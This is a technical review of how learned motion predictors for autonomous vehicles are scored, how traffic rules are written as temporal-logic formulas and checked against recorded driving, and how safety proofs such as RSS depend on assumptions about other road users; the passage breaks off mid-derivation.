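# Safety assurance of learned prediction and behaviour models for autonomous vehicles under formal specifications

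## What the models predict and what a formal specification can say about them

Motion prediction software in an autonomous vehicle estimates where other road users will be a few seconds from now. Most systems do this with neural networks trained on recorded traffic. These networks contain no written rules for an inspector to read, and *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) names this opacity as a barrier to formal verification and safety certification. Formal verification means proving, by mathematics or exhaustive computation, that a system meets a formal specification. A formal specification is a requirement written in logic or mathematics, precisely enough for a computer to check.

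### From perception to planning

A car is waiting in a side road while an autonomous vehicle (the "ego vehicle") approaches on the main road at 50 km/h. The ego vehicle's perception software turns camera images and laser range measurements into a list of boxes, each with a position, speed and heading. One box represents the waiting car. A predictor, a learned model that forecasts motion, takes the boxes' recent history and a map and returns likely future paths for each road user. The planner uses these forecasts to choose the ego vehicle's path, and a controller converts that path into steering and braking. The cycle repeats as new measurements arrive. *Closing the Loop* (2025), a study of predictors inside a driving simulator, uses the same chain.

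*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi et al., 2023), which introduced a widely used dataset of recorded traffic scenes, describes forecasts as the main input to the planner. If the predictor gives the waiting car almost no chance of pulling out, the planner is unlikely to slow the ego vehicle. At 50 km/h the ego vehicle covers about 83 m in six seconds, so the forecast has to be roughly right well before the two vehicles meet.

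### Inputs, outputs and training

Each of the 250,000 scenes in Argoverse 2 lasts 11 seconds. The predictor receives a local map of lanes and crossings, along with the position, velocity and orientation of every tracked road user, sampled ten times a second for the first five seconds. It must forecast the remaining six seconds. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which is harder in this respect because it provides about one second of history and requires an eight-second forecast.

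The predictor estimates P(Y | X, I), the probability of future motion Y given the observed tracks X and the context I (map, traffic lights, road geometry). It can't list every possible path, so for the benchmarks it outputs a few, usually six, called modes, each with a probability. For the waiting car, one mode might be staying put, another pulling out and turning towards the ego vehicle, and a third pulling out and turning away.

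Training data is easy to obtain because each recording shows what the road user did next. The network takes the first seconds of a scene as input and makes its forecasts, which the training procedure compares with the recorded path. Training commonly penalises only the mode closest to that path, as Ettinger and colleagues did for their baseline models, so the other modes can cover other manoeuvres. Penalising all six would pull them towards one compromise path that few drivers would choose, perhaps one that leaves the car halfway out of the side road.

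### Displacement error

The standard scores measure distance. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast position and the true position, averaged over all time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step only. With several modes the benchmarks score the best one, hence minADE and minFDE. For K modes, T time steps, true positions s and forecast positions ŝ:

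minADE = min over k of (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŝₜᵏ − sₜ‖

minFDE = min over k of ‖ŝ_Tᵏ − s_T‖

Suppose the car pulls out, accelerating at 2 m/s², and the predictor had returned two modes for the next three seconds. The distances below are measured along the car's path.

| Time | True distance moved | Mode "waits" (80%) | Mode "pulls out" (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 m | 0 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 4 m | 0 m | 3 m |
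| 3 s | 9 m | 0 m | 7.5 m |
| Average error | | 4.67 m | 0.83 m |
| Final error | | 9 m | 1.5 m |

The scene has a minADE of 0.83 m and a minFDE of 1.5 m on the benchmark. It also counts as a hit, because Argoverse 2 registers a miss only when no mode ends within 2 m of the truth. Yet the mode the predictor rated most likely was wrong by 9 m. The metrics use the mode that turned out to be best, which the planner cannot know because it has to choose before the car moves.

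Researchers have partial remedies for this. One is Brier-minFDE, which adds (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability of the best mode (*Foresight in Motion*, 2025). In the example that gives 1.5 + 0.64 = 2.14. But the penalty cannot exceed 1, so if the predictor had given the pulling-out mode 1% instead of 20%, the score would have risen only to 2.48. Those two forecasts are very different to a planner. Ettinger and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, mean average precision, which penalises confident forecasts that turn out wrong. In their tests, minADE kept improving as they allowed the model more guesses, while mean average precision levelled off at three to six guesses.

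The gap between the best of six and a single guess is large on real data too. Wilson and colleagues report that the winner of the 2022 Argoverse 2 competition had a final error of 1.36 m on the best of its six predictions and 4.61 m on a single guess. Single-guess results have improved only modestly since. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026), in *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, ran three recent predictors on the same benchmark, and the best scored 4.40 on a single-guess final error that includes the confidence penalty. That penalty is at most 1, so the distance itself was at least 3.4 m, about the width of a traffic lane. The scoring conventions have also changed little, and *HiMAP* (2026) still uses minADE, minFDE and the 2 m threshold.

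None of this makes the learned models poor. In a preliminary version of Argoverse 2, a baseline that kept each vehicle at its current velocity ended up 17.4 m away on average. (The dataset's makers had deliberately picked scenes with unusual motion, so the figure overstates how badly that baseline would do in ordinary traffic.)

### Joint forecasts and behaviour models

Most predictors forecast each road user separately, so they can misjudge how likely two actions are to occur together when one driver's choice depends on another's. Ettinger and colleagues illustrate their dataset with a car that pulls into a street only after an approaching car has turned off it. If the approaching car turns off half the time, a predictor that treats the two cars separately may correctly give a 50% chance that it turns off and a 50% chance that the other car pulls out. But combining these forecasts as if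 they were independent gives a 25% chance that the approaching car carries on and the other pulls out in front of it, which both drivers are trying to avoid.

A joint forecast assigns a probability to a combination of paths. According to *MotionLM* (2023), Waymo's interactive challenge requires six weighted pairs of paths for two interacting road users, whereas the ordinary challenge requires six weighted paths for each one. Ettinger and colleagues compared joint and separate forecasting using otherwise similar simple networks, and found a modest benefit from joint forecasting only at the longer horizons. For vehicles, both models had a minADE of 0.65 m at three seconds, but at eight seconds the joint model had 3.81 m and the separate one 4.16 m.

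Even a joint forecast is made once and not updated, whereas a behaviour model acts as a road user step by step, usually in a simulator, and reacts to what the others have just done. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first public competition for such models. Each entry had to control up to 128 road users for eight seconds, responding to the updated scene every tenth of a second. The competition required this because replayed traffic does not react to changes. At the side road, if the simulated ego vehicle brakes earlier than the real one did, a replayed car will still move exactly as it did in the recording. Montali and colleagues find that replayed traffic looks far more aggressive than real drivers because it never gives way, while simple hand-written driver models are too accommodating.

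The same network can often serve both purposes. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), the winning entry of 2023, predicts the next second of motion, executes the first tenth of it, discards the rest and predicts again. The tests differ, however. An open-loop test compares a forecast with a recording, and small errors stay small. In a closed-loop test, the model's output becomes its next input, and a model that learned only from recordings may drift into situations that no recording contains. A low minADE therefore does not guarantee good closed-loop driving.

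### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is the usual language for stating requirements on motion because it describes quantities that change over time. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) starts from predicates, which compare a measured quantity with a constant, such as "gap > 5 m". Logical connectives (not, and, or, implies) and temporal operators join predicates into formulas. "Always[0,3] φ" is true if φ holds at every moment from now until three seconds from now. "Eventually[0,3] φ" is true if φ holds at least once in that period. "φ until ψ" is true if φ keeps holding up to a moment at which ψ holds, which suits rules like "stay behind the line until the light is green".

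Besides true or false, every formula has a robustness value, a number that measures by how much a path satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). The calculation works from the inside out:

- for "quantity > c", subtract c from the quantity
- for "not φ", flip the sign of φ's value
- for "φ and ψ", take the smaller of the two values, and for "φ or ψ" the larger
- for "always", take the smallest value over the interval, and for "eventually" the largest

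In the side-road example, the car has now pulled out and the ego vehicle is braking behind it. The gap, measured once a second, is 9, 7, 6 and 5.5 m, and the requirement is that it always stays at least 5 m. Subtracting 5 from each measurement gives 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The robustness value is the smallest of these, 0.5 m, which means the ego vehicle met the requirement with half a metre to spare. If the last gap had been 4.2 m, the value would have been −0.8 m, however large the earlier gaps were. On the original measurements, "eventually the gap is at least 8 m" holds with a value of 1 m because of the first measurement alone.

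The calculation gives one value for each mode of a forecast. Suppose the predictor returns two modes for the car in front. In the first, which has a probability of 90%, the car accelerates away and the gaps are the ones above. In the second, the driver hesitates halfway through the turn, and the gaps for the same ego plan are 9, 6, 3.5 and 2 m. The value is 0.5 m for the first mode and −3 m for the second, so the plan has a 10% probability of violating the requirement if the predictor's probabilities are accurate.

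The robustness value does not show whether the vehicles are closing or drawing apart. If the gaps occur in reverse order, as 5.5, 6, 7 and 9 m, the value is still 0.5 m, although the vehicles are now drawing apart. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, object that the usual definition leaves out how vehicles can move. Their alternative samples many paths that the ego vehicle could take next, combines them with predicted or recorded paths for the other vehicles, and measures how often the predicate would keep its present truth value. This measure is closer to what a driver means by a margin, but it depends on a prediction.

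A rule written as an implication is satisfied whenever its condition is false. For example, "if the light is red, the car stays behind the line" is satisfied whenever the light is green, whatever the car does. A set of recordings may therefore show a high rate of compliance just because most of them contain no red light.

### Three things a specification can constrain

"The system satisfies its specification" can mean quite different things, because the same logic can describe the road user being predicted, the network as a mathematical function, or the ego vehicle's own driving.

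Suppose a car is waiting at a red light on a side road, and a specification requires it to stay behind the line until the light is green. Checking a forecast against this formula shows whether the predicted path obeys the rule, but not whether the driver will. Kohaut and colleagues use such rules in the predictor itself, scoring each of six candidate paths for compliance with traffic rules and multiplying that score by the network's own probability. In a simplified case with two candidates, the network might give "stays" 70% and "goes" 30%, perhaps because the car has begun to creep forward. If the compliance scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of "goes" drops from 30% to about 4.5% after renormalization. This improves the forecast if the driver is law-abiding, but removes most of the warning if the driver is about to run the light.

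Kohaut and colleagues anticipate the problem. If every candidate breaks the rules about equally, the compliance scores cancel out and the network's probabilities don't change. A second learned component also switches the rules off in scenes where they are unlikely to help. But its training target is expected displacement error, so whether it switches the rules off for the rare driver who runs a red light must again be tested empirically. Turning traffic law into such formulas is also difficult. Both the checks on recorded driving and the experiments with rule-guided training use this kind of specification.

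A typical specification on the network requires that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, so that if no measured position moves by more than ε, no forecast position moves by more than δ. Specifications of this kind do not involve traffic rules. The property is called perturbation robustness and is unrelated to the robustness value of STL. A network that has it gives stable forecasts when perception is slightly off, which matters because perception on the road is noisier than in some of the training data. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, built their tracks with offline software that could use later frames as well as earlier ones, and it located vehicles more accurately than a baseline detector of the kind that runs on board.

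A stable network can still be wrong, since one that always predicts "stays put" passes any stability test. Too much stability may also be undesirable at the side road, because the first 20 cm of creeping forward is a small change in the input but should change the forecast substantially. Choosing ε and δ therefore takes judgement about driving as much as about mathematics. Verification of the prediction network itself deals with stability properties of this kind.

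The third possibility is to constrain the ego vehicle acting on the forecast, for example by requiring that it never collide, or that it always keep enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes without warning. Lin and colleagues use formal traffic rules in this way, as requirements on the ego vehicle's planner. These requirements concern the safety of the driving, which depends only partly on the predictor. A cautious planner may avoid the red-light runner despite a bad forecast, and a poor planner can hit a car whose path the predictor got right. The ego vehicle also cannot rule out every collision, since another driver can run into it while it is stationary. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, point out that a vehicle can only be expected to avoid avoidable collisions, and deciding which those are requires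 assumptions about what others will do. Proofs about the ego vehicle depend on such assumptions, while simulation and road data test it among simulated or real road users.

A predictor could meet specifications of all three kinds and still make inaccurate forecasts. How often its forecasts match what happens is a statistical question that logic can only help to state.

### What assurance means

Zhao and colleagues define safety assurance as the capability to keep risks from developing into harm when they emerge. Engineers also use the term for the evidence of that capability, which developers present in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. ISO 26262 covers harm caused by component failures, while ISO 21448 covers harm that arises when everything works as designed, which includes most prediction errors. For example,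 if a network assigns a 1% probability to a car pulling out and the car then does so, a hardware check would find no malfunction.

A low average error is weak evidence for assurance, mainly because a large error in one scene barely changes an average over many. A predictor with a final error of 0.5 m in 999 scenes and 9 m in one has an average error of 0.51 m, almost the same as a predictor with an error of 0.5 m in every scene. Zhao and colleagues raise a similar objection to counting test miles, most of which may come from easy and repetitive roads. They would rather measure coverage by dividing the conditions in which the vehicle may operate into cells and requiring a safe result in each one. A thousand successes on an empty road would then fill only one cell. They concede that nobody has yet agreed how large a cell should be. Formal methods could cover every case at once, but only within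 a simplified model of traffic, and Zhao and colleagues rate these methods lowest for model realism among those they compare.

Displacement error also does not depend on the direction of the mistake. If the waiting car stops at the line, a forecast that puts it 2 m behind the line and one that puts it 2 m into the main road score the same, although the second makes the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily. If the car ends up 2 m into the road and the forecast had it at the line, the error is again 2 m, but there may be a crash.

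A predictor trained without the state of the traffic signals can score almost as well as one trained with it. Ettinger and colleagues trained their baseline both ways, keeping the map and the interactions between road users in both versions. For vehicles, adding the signals reduced the average error from 1.36 m to 1.34 m and the miss rate from 26% to 25%. This may be partly because the movement of other cars reveals the state of the signal, or because few of the scenes depended on a signal.

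## Traffic rules checked against recorded driving: why correct behaviour is hard to specify

Section 4(1) of the StVO, Germany's road traffic regulation, requires a driver to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. It gives no distance in metres and qualifies the duty with "as a rule". Drivers manage with this wording, and a court can settle the details after an accident, but a program that checks whether a recorded or predicted path obeys the rule requires a formula. Whoever writes the formula has to make decisions that the legislators did not make.

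### One German rule as a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) formalised this rule and eight others for German motorways. For each rule, they collected the statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, restated the rule in precise everyday language so that lawyers could check it, and then defined the terms and assembled the formula. The restated distance rule requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the ego vehicle has a fixed time to restore a safe distance.

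The formula is in metric temporal logic (MTL), a relative of STL whose building blocks are true-or-false statements rather than measured quantities. For any other vehicle o, it amounts to:

always( o is in the ego vehicle's lane ∧ o is in front ∧ ¬once[0, 3 s](o began to cut in) ⇒ gap > d )

"Once[0, 3 s]" looks backwards and means "at some moment in the last three seconds". The safe distance d is

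d = v²/(2a) − vₒ²/(2aₒ) + v·t

where v and vₒ are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the vehicle in front, a and aₒ are the hardest braking each can manage, and t is the ego vehicle's reaction time. The first term is the ego vehicle's braking distance, the second is the other vehicle's, and the third is how far the ego vehicle travels before its brakes engage.

Maierhofer and colleagues set the ego vehicle's deceleration a to 10 m/s², the front vehicle's deceleration aₒ to 10.5 m/s² and the reaction time t to 0.3 s. If both vehicles travel at 120 km/h, the ego vehicle covers 10 m during the reaction time and needs another 55.6 m to brake to a stop, while the front vehicle needs 52.9 m. The required gap is 12.6 m, or about three car lengths. If the ego vehicle travels at 130 km/h and the front vehicle stays at 120 km/h, the gap rises to 23.1 m.

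A reaction time of 0.3 s suits a computer better than a person. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) used 1 s for the same German rule, which raises the gap given by the formula above at 120 km/h from 12.6 m to 36 m. If worn tyres limited the ego vehicle's braking to 8 m/s², it would need 26.5 m even with a 0.3 s reaction time. Rizaldi used a theorem prover in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2019) to show that a safe-distance expression of this kind is sound, but the braking and reaction values are assumptions in such a proof. He also points to a formally verified controller whose designers had assumed that 5 m was safe.

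Some other decisions are less visible. Two vehicles count as sharing a lane if they touch any lane in common, so a car straddling a line is in both lanes. A vehicle counts as cutting in if it touches more than one lane, including the ego vehicle's, and points towards the ego vehicle's side. The three-second grace period comes from the researchers' own list of parameters, not from the statute. If a car cuts in and three seconds later both vehicles are travelling at 120 km/h with 12 m between them, the ego vehicle has broken the rule by 0.6 m. With a four-second grace period, it might not have. *SanDRA* (2025), which lets a large language model choose manoeuvres and then verifies them, still uses the same distance rule as its worked example.

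### How often recorded drivers complied

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas against highD, a dataset of vehicle paths recorded by drones above German motorways. They evaluated more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Obey the speed limit | 77.92% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
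| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Form an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.56% |

The three perfect scores mean little because the situations they concern did not occur in the recordings. The safe-distance score is lenient because it assumes that drivers react as fast as a computer. Any longer reaction time would have lowered the score.

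The violations were also spread across many vehicles rather than concentrated in a reckless minority that both speeds and tailgates. The failure rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of vehicles failed at least one rule, so at most about 2% of vehicles can have broken more than one. The overlap may be small because speeding requires an open road and tailgating requires a car in front.

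Esterle and colleagues replayed one German and one Chinese merging scene from INTERACTION, a dataset of dense traffic. Drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time in the German scene and about 4% in the Chinese one. These figures are not comparable with the 37% for highD, which is a share of vehicles rather than of time. A vehicle that follows too closely for only a tenth of the time still counts fully in a share of vehicles.

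The choice of denominator matters even more for lane changes. Roughly one in four lane changes left less than a safe distance to the vehicle behind. But because a lane change counts only at the instant a vehicle crosses the line, the violation rate is close to zero when calculated over the length of the whole recording.

Intersections show the same effect. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, checked their rules against inD, a dataset of drone recordings of German intersections. Their stop-sign rule requires a vehicle to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line before crossing it. About 90% of vehicles counted as compliant, but most of these never passed a stop sign. If one vehicle in five had passed one, the 10% that failed would be half of the vehicles the rule applied to. The usual failures were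 rolling through slowly and stopping on the line or just beyond it.

Almost all vehicles obeyed the priority rules and gave way when turning left. Yet the same study quotes German accident statistics for 2019 in which priority mistakes caused 17.6% of car accidents, while following too closely caused 16.1%. This suggests that a rule drivers rarely break can matter as much for safety as one they break daily, although the comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different roads.

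A high violation rate can also indicate a bad formula. Esterle and colleagues say that a rate near 100% would probably mean an error in the formalisation, and they used the recordings to correct their definitions. This is sensible, but it makes the final percentages a less independent test of the drivers. There is also no obvious rate below which violations should be attributed to the drivers rather than the formula.

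### Why the law is hard to write down

Vague terms are the most familiar problem. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher speed" than the other vehicle. Esterle and colleagues found a court ruling that puts the difference at 10 km/h for trucks and, having no better figure, applied it to cars. In *No driver, No Regulation?*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) divided the 25 driving-related articles of a Chinese traffic regulation into more than 90 clauses and found no further definition of the duty to "not hinder" others.

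Even careful researchers can interpret the same traffic rule differently. The StVO limits drivers to a speed at which they have constant control of the vehicle. Esterle and colleagues interpret this as a limit on acceleration, set by the grip of the tyres. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) replaces it with a requirement to stay below the speed limit. A car sliding on ice at 100 km/h in a 120 km/h zone violates the first version but satisfies the second.

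Exceptions to traffic rules add more vague terms, and each exception needs its own definition. Drivers in Germany must keep to the right, except in dense traffic on multi-lane roads, in built-up areas away from motorways, and in some circumstances on roads with three or more lanes. The StVO gives no figure for "dense traffic", so Esterle and colleagues defined it as eight or more vehicles within 20 m. Under this definition, passing on the right may become lawful when the number of vehicles within 20 m rises from seven to eight.

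Rules can also contradict each other. Where a lane ends, the German zipper rule requires drivers in the continuing lane to let vehicles in one at a time. But traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has the right of way, and according to Esterle and colleagues, the StVO makes no exception for the zipper rule. If the driver in the continuing lane refuses to make room, the merging driver has no right to force a way in, and courts often divide the blame after a collision. In some countries, the rules do not define who has priority at an uncontrolled intersection when everyone arrives at once.

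The same driving may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. China's expressway rule sets fixed following distances of 100 m above 100 km/h and at least 50 m below it. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) examined German law using American recordings and filled in the missing following distance with a common US recommendation, the distance the car covers in three seconds. The table gives the gap each version requires when both vehicles travel at the same speed.

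| Version of the rule | 90 km/h | 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| German formula, 0.3 s reaction time | 9.0 m | 12.6 m |
| German formula, 1 s reaction time | 26.5 m | 36.0 m |
| Three-second rule | 75 m | 100 m |
| Chinese expressway rule | 50 m | 100 m |

A driver 40 m behind another car at 120 km/h satisfies both German versions and breaks the other two. In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) turned parts of the UK Highway Code into database queries. They expect that manufacturers may have to recertify vehicles for each country unless governments harmonise their codes.

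The Chinese numbers are precise, but they don't suit congested traffic. Yu and colleagues encoded the rule as written, so it requires a distance of more than 50 m even in a traffic jam. A companion rule sets a minimum speed of 60 km/h. Because some of their motorway recordings contain congestion, they report high violation rates for both speed and distance.

Many rules depend on what a driver intends. Which traffic light applies to a car may depend on whether it is about to turn. A motorway rule forbids the ego vehicle from moving into the right-hand lane when a car ahead is about to join from a ramp, and the formula checks whether that car joins later. A complete recording shows whether it did, but a vehicle on the road has to predict it. A predictor using the rule would therefore already need part of the forecast the rule was meant to improve.

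Yu and colleagues designed a monitor to run inside a moving vehicle. From past motion alone, a monitor cannot distinguish a simple lane change to the right from the start of an illegal pass on the right, so they gave it the ego vehicle's planned manoeuvre. This solves the problem for the ego vehicle but not for the cars around it, because the monitor has no access to their plans.

Small violations are common, and a true-or-false formula treats them like large ones. A driver at 121 km/h in a 120 km/h zone fails the speed rule just as one at 180 km/h does. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* found that drivers violated the distance rule by around 10% on average, and gives the example of an 8.5 m gap where 9 m was required. Even in simulation, about 18% of vehicles in the intersection study by Maierhofer and colleagues broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.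 An STL robustness value would distinguish a violation of half a metre from one of ten metres, but someone would still have to decide how much is tolerable.

### Lawful, foreseeable and actual behaviour

When engineers call another road user's behaviour "correct", they may mean that it is lawful, that a competent driver should be ready for it, or that it matches what happened. At a stop sign, the law requires drivers to stop before the line. A competent driver should expect that some will roll across at walking pace. On a particular day, a distracted driver may actually cross at 40 km/h.

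Lawfulness is the natural standard for the ego vehicle's own driving and for questions of blame. Harper and colleagues argue that a vehicle that follows every rule a human driver is legally expected to follow behaves comparably to human drivers, and should be acceptable or at least legal. The ego vehicle's planner needs to account for the foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which standards bodies have tried to list as scenarios, some of which *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) turns into formulas. A predictor has to predict what other road users actually do, because that is what the ego vehicle will encounter.

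Restricting a predictor to lawful behaviour confuses these standards and delays its warnings. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign on a side road at 40 km/h. An unhurried driver would brake at no more than 2 m/s², above which the German motorway formulas treat braking as abrupt, and so would have to start by about 31 m before the line. If the car has not slowed by then, a predictor that allows for violations can start to raise the probability that the car will run the sign.

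A predictor restricted to lawful paths must keep forecasting that the car will stop, with increasingly hard braking. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², a lawful path exists until it is 7.7 m from the line, only 0.7 s before it crosses. The restriction delays the warning by about two seconds, during which an ego vehicle on the main road at 50 km/h travels 29 m. The predictor assigns the violation a prior probability of zero, which no observation can raise.

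Ignoring the law would also discard useful information. At the inD intersections nearly everyone gave way as required, so the priority rules are a good guide to what most drivers there will do. It is probably sensible to treat each rule as evidence, weighted by how often people obey it in that kind of situation. Some networks also forecast violations directly. This weighting needs compliance rates among the drivers to whom a rule applied, and the 90% figure for stop signs is not such a rate.

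### Ranking the rules

Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, handle conflicts between rules by ordering them by priority. When the ego vehicle cannot satisfy all the rules, it breaks the less important ones. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that later work sorted the rules into ranked classes so that any two can be compared.

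Choosing the order of the rules is difficult. Suppose an ego vehicle follows three rules, from most to least important: do not collide, do not cross a solid line, do not hold up traffic. If it is behind a broken-down van on a road with a solid centre line, it will wait indefinitely, because no amount of delay outweighs crossing the line. If the last two rules are swapped, it will pass the van when the road is clear, but it will also cross solid lines to pass a slow tractor. The designer could add an exception for stationary obstacles, but then the order alone would no longer determine what the vehicle does.

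A predictor also needs to know what the driver ahead will sacrifice, and a ranking only describes what a driver should sacrifice. The driver's choice can depend on motives that a rulebook leaves out, such as being late for work. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Cho and Oh, describes a controller that learns how far to satisfy each rule when it cannot satisfy them all, with the aim of behaving much as humans do. This is closer to what a predictor needs, though the controller may also learn bad human habits such as tailgating.

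The order could also come from public opinion. Helou and colleagues collected human judgements of driving for this purpose in *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021). Such judgements suit the ego vehicle, which should drive in a way that people find reasonable. They are weaker evidence of how other drivers behave, because people disapprove of things they do themselves. For example, the 37% of motorway drivers who follow too closely probably would not all defend it if asked.

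### Writing exceptions in, and learning rules from data

Exceptions are easier to manage when they have a fixed place in the formula. Esterle and colleagues write every rule as a premise and a conclusion, and add the negation of each exception to the premise. Their ban on passing on the right applies only if the vehicle is not in an acceleration lane, a lane that splits off, or dense traffic, and is not in a built-up area unless it is on a motorway. Yu and colleagues build their rules in layers. The overtaking rule uses the lane-change rule, which uses the rule against driving along a lane line, so an engineer can correct a definition in one place.

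This makes the formulas easier to read and extend, and a lawyer can see which exceptions are missing, but those exceptions still have to be written. The intersection study by Maierhofer and colleagues leaves out signals from police officers, pedestrians, cyclists and buses, all of which a city driver may encounter. Exceptions also cannot cover drivers who break the rule without a legal excuse.

Another option is to learn the rule, or at least its thresholds, from recordings. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) presents Quivr, a system that does this for patterns of motion. An engineer labels a few paths as matching or not matching, and Quivr tries query structures with the numbers left blank. For each example, it calculates the threshold at which the query's result would change, and discards every value that would contradict the engineer's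 label.

In one small Quivr example, a query should match a car with speeds of 0.5 and then 0.8, but not one with speeds of 0.9 and then 0.6. If the query has the form "first speed at least x, second speed at least y", the first car matches only if x is at most 0.5 and y is at most 0.8. With x that low, the second car fails to match only if y is above 0.6. Any y above 0.6 and up to 0.8 therefore fits both labels. When several queries fit, Quivr asks the engineer to label more paths. Tuning such numbers by hand can take up to an hour per query.

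Quivr finds the events its users ask for, such as one car turning in front of another. Problems arise when a method is instead meant to learn a norm from examples of ordinary traffic. Suppose ten drivers pass a stop sign, and their lowest speeds are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 18 km/h. A method that looks for a threshold satisfied by nine in ten drivers will produce the rule "slow to 7 km/h or less". Six of the ten drivers broke the actual rule, which is to stop, but five of those six comply with the learned one.

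The learned rule describes what drivers do at this sign better than the law does, and a predictor could use it well. If the ego vehicle were required to follow it, however, a common offence would count as correct driving. Yu and colleagues also use recorded driving to set thresholds that Chinese law leaves undefined, which is reasonable. Relying on recorded driving is riskier where the law does define correct behaviour and drivers ignore it.

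### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand requires people who know both law and logic, and most groups have covered only motorways or simple intersections. TR2MTL uses a large language model to write them. Manas and colleagues assembled 50 traffic rules, mostly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and wrote a reference formula for each. The prompt contained a template of the allowed operators and two worked examples, which in the main version also showed the reasoning step by step. They ran each translation five times, took the majority answer and checked it by hand, accepting any formula with the same meaning as the reference.

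| Model | With step-by-step reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.91% | 43.75% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.66% | 39.58% |
| StarCoder | 50.00% | 12.50% |
| Falcon-7b | 37.50% | 12.50% |
| Bloomz | 22.91% | 10.41% |

The percentages correspond to a test on 48 rules, presumably the 50 rules minus the two in the prompt, so GPT-4 translated 35 correctly. With so few rules, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 59% to 83%. The models date from 2023, and current ones would probably score higher. On a larger set of 810 instructions for drones, GPT-4 scored 57.91%, while a model trained specifically for that task scored 69.36%.

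Every formula from the best model was grammatical, so a syntax checker would have missed all of its errors. The most common mistakes were in the logical connectives. For example, one rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", and only the GPT models correctly translated "and" as "or". A literal translation would apply only to a vehicle that is at a roundabout and a crossroads at the same time. No vehicle ever is, so every recorded driver would comply with the formula regardless of how they drove, and the results would wrongly suggest excellent driving.

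Manas and colleagues had also removed much of the difficulty beforehand by replacing vague phrases with definite ones and merging rules that refer to each other. At this stage they turned the rule about constant control into a speed limit, so even a perfect translation would have kept that interpretation. They present TR2MTL as an assistant whose output a person corrects, which seems right.

Newer systems interpret traffic law during driving instead of using a fixed formula. The 2025 survey by Manas and colleagues describes one that retrieves the regulations relevant to the scene and has a language model interpret them for the planner, for instance when the vehicle meets a school bus with flashing lights. This handles regional differences better, and the model explains its advice in words. But there is no longer a fixed formula that a lawyer can review once, or that a program can check against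 thousands of recorded drivers to count how many violate it.

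## Proofs that rest on assumptions about other road users

An ego vehicle can be safe without an accurate forecast if it is ready for everything that other road users could do within stated limits. A gap that is long enough for the hardest braking the car ahead can manage is also long enough for gentler braking, so the planner does not need a forecast of how hard that car will brake. The predictor still helps the planner choose a smooth path, but a wrong forecast need not cause a collision. The proof depends on other road users staying within the limits.

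Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed the best-known scheme of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted an alternative to showing safety by miles driven. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers in the United States at about one per million hours. Showing that a machine is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to start again after any change to the planning software. A proof about a separate safety rule still holds after such changes. Zhao and colleagues also rate formal methods above simulation and road tests on the cost of verifying a vehicle again after an update.

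### The distance to the car ahead

Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car in the same lane, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car ahead may brake at up to b_max = 8 m/s². The ego vehicle takes ρ = 0.5 s to respond, and in the worst case accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at no less than b_min = 4 m/s².

During the response time the ego vehicle covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m, and its speed rises to 21 m/s. Braking from 21 m/s takes another 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 m, so it needs 65.4 m to stop. The car ahead stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. The gap has to make up the difference, which is 40.4 m. In general, with v_r for the speed of the rear car and v_f for that of the front car:

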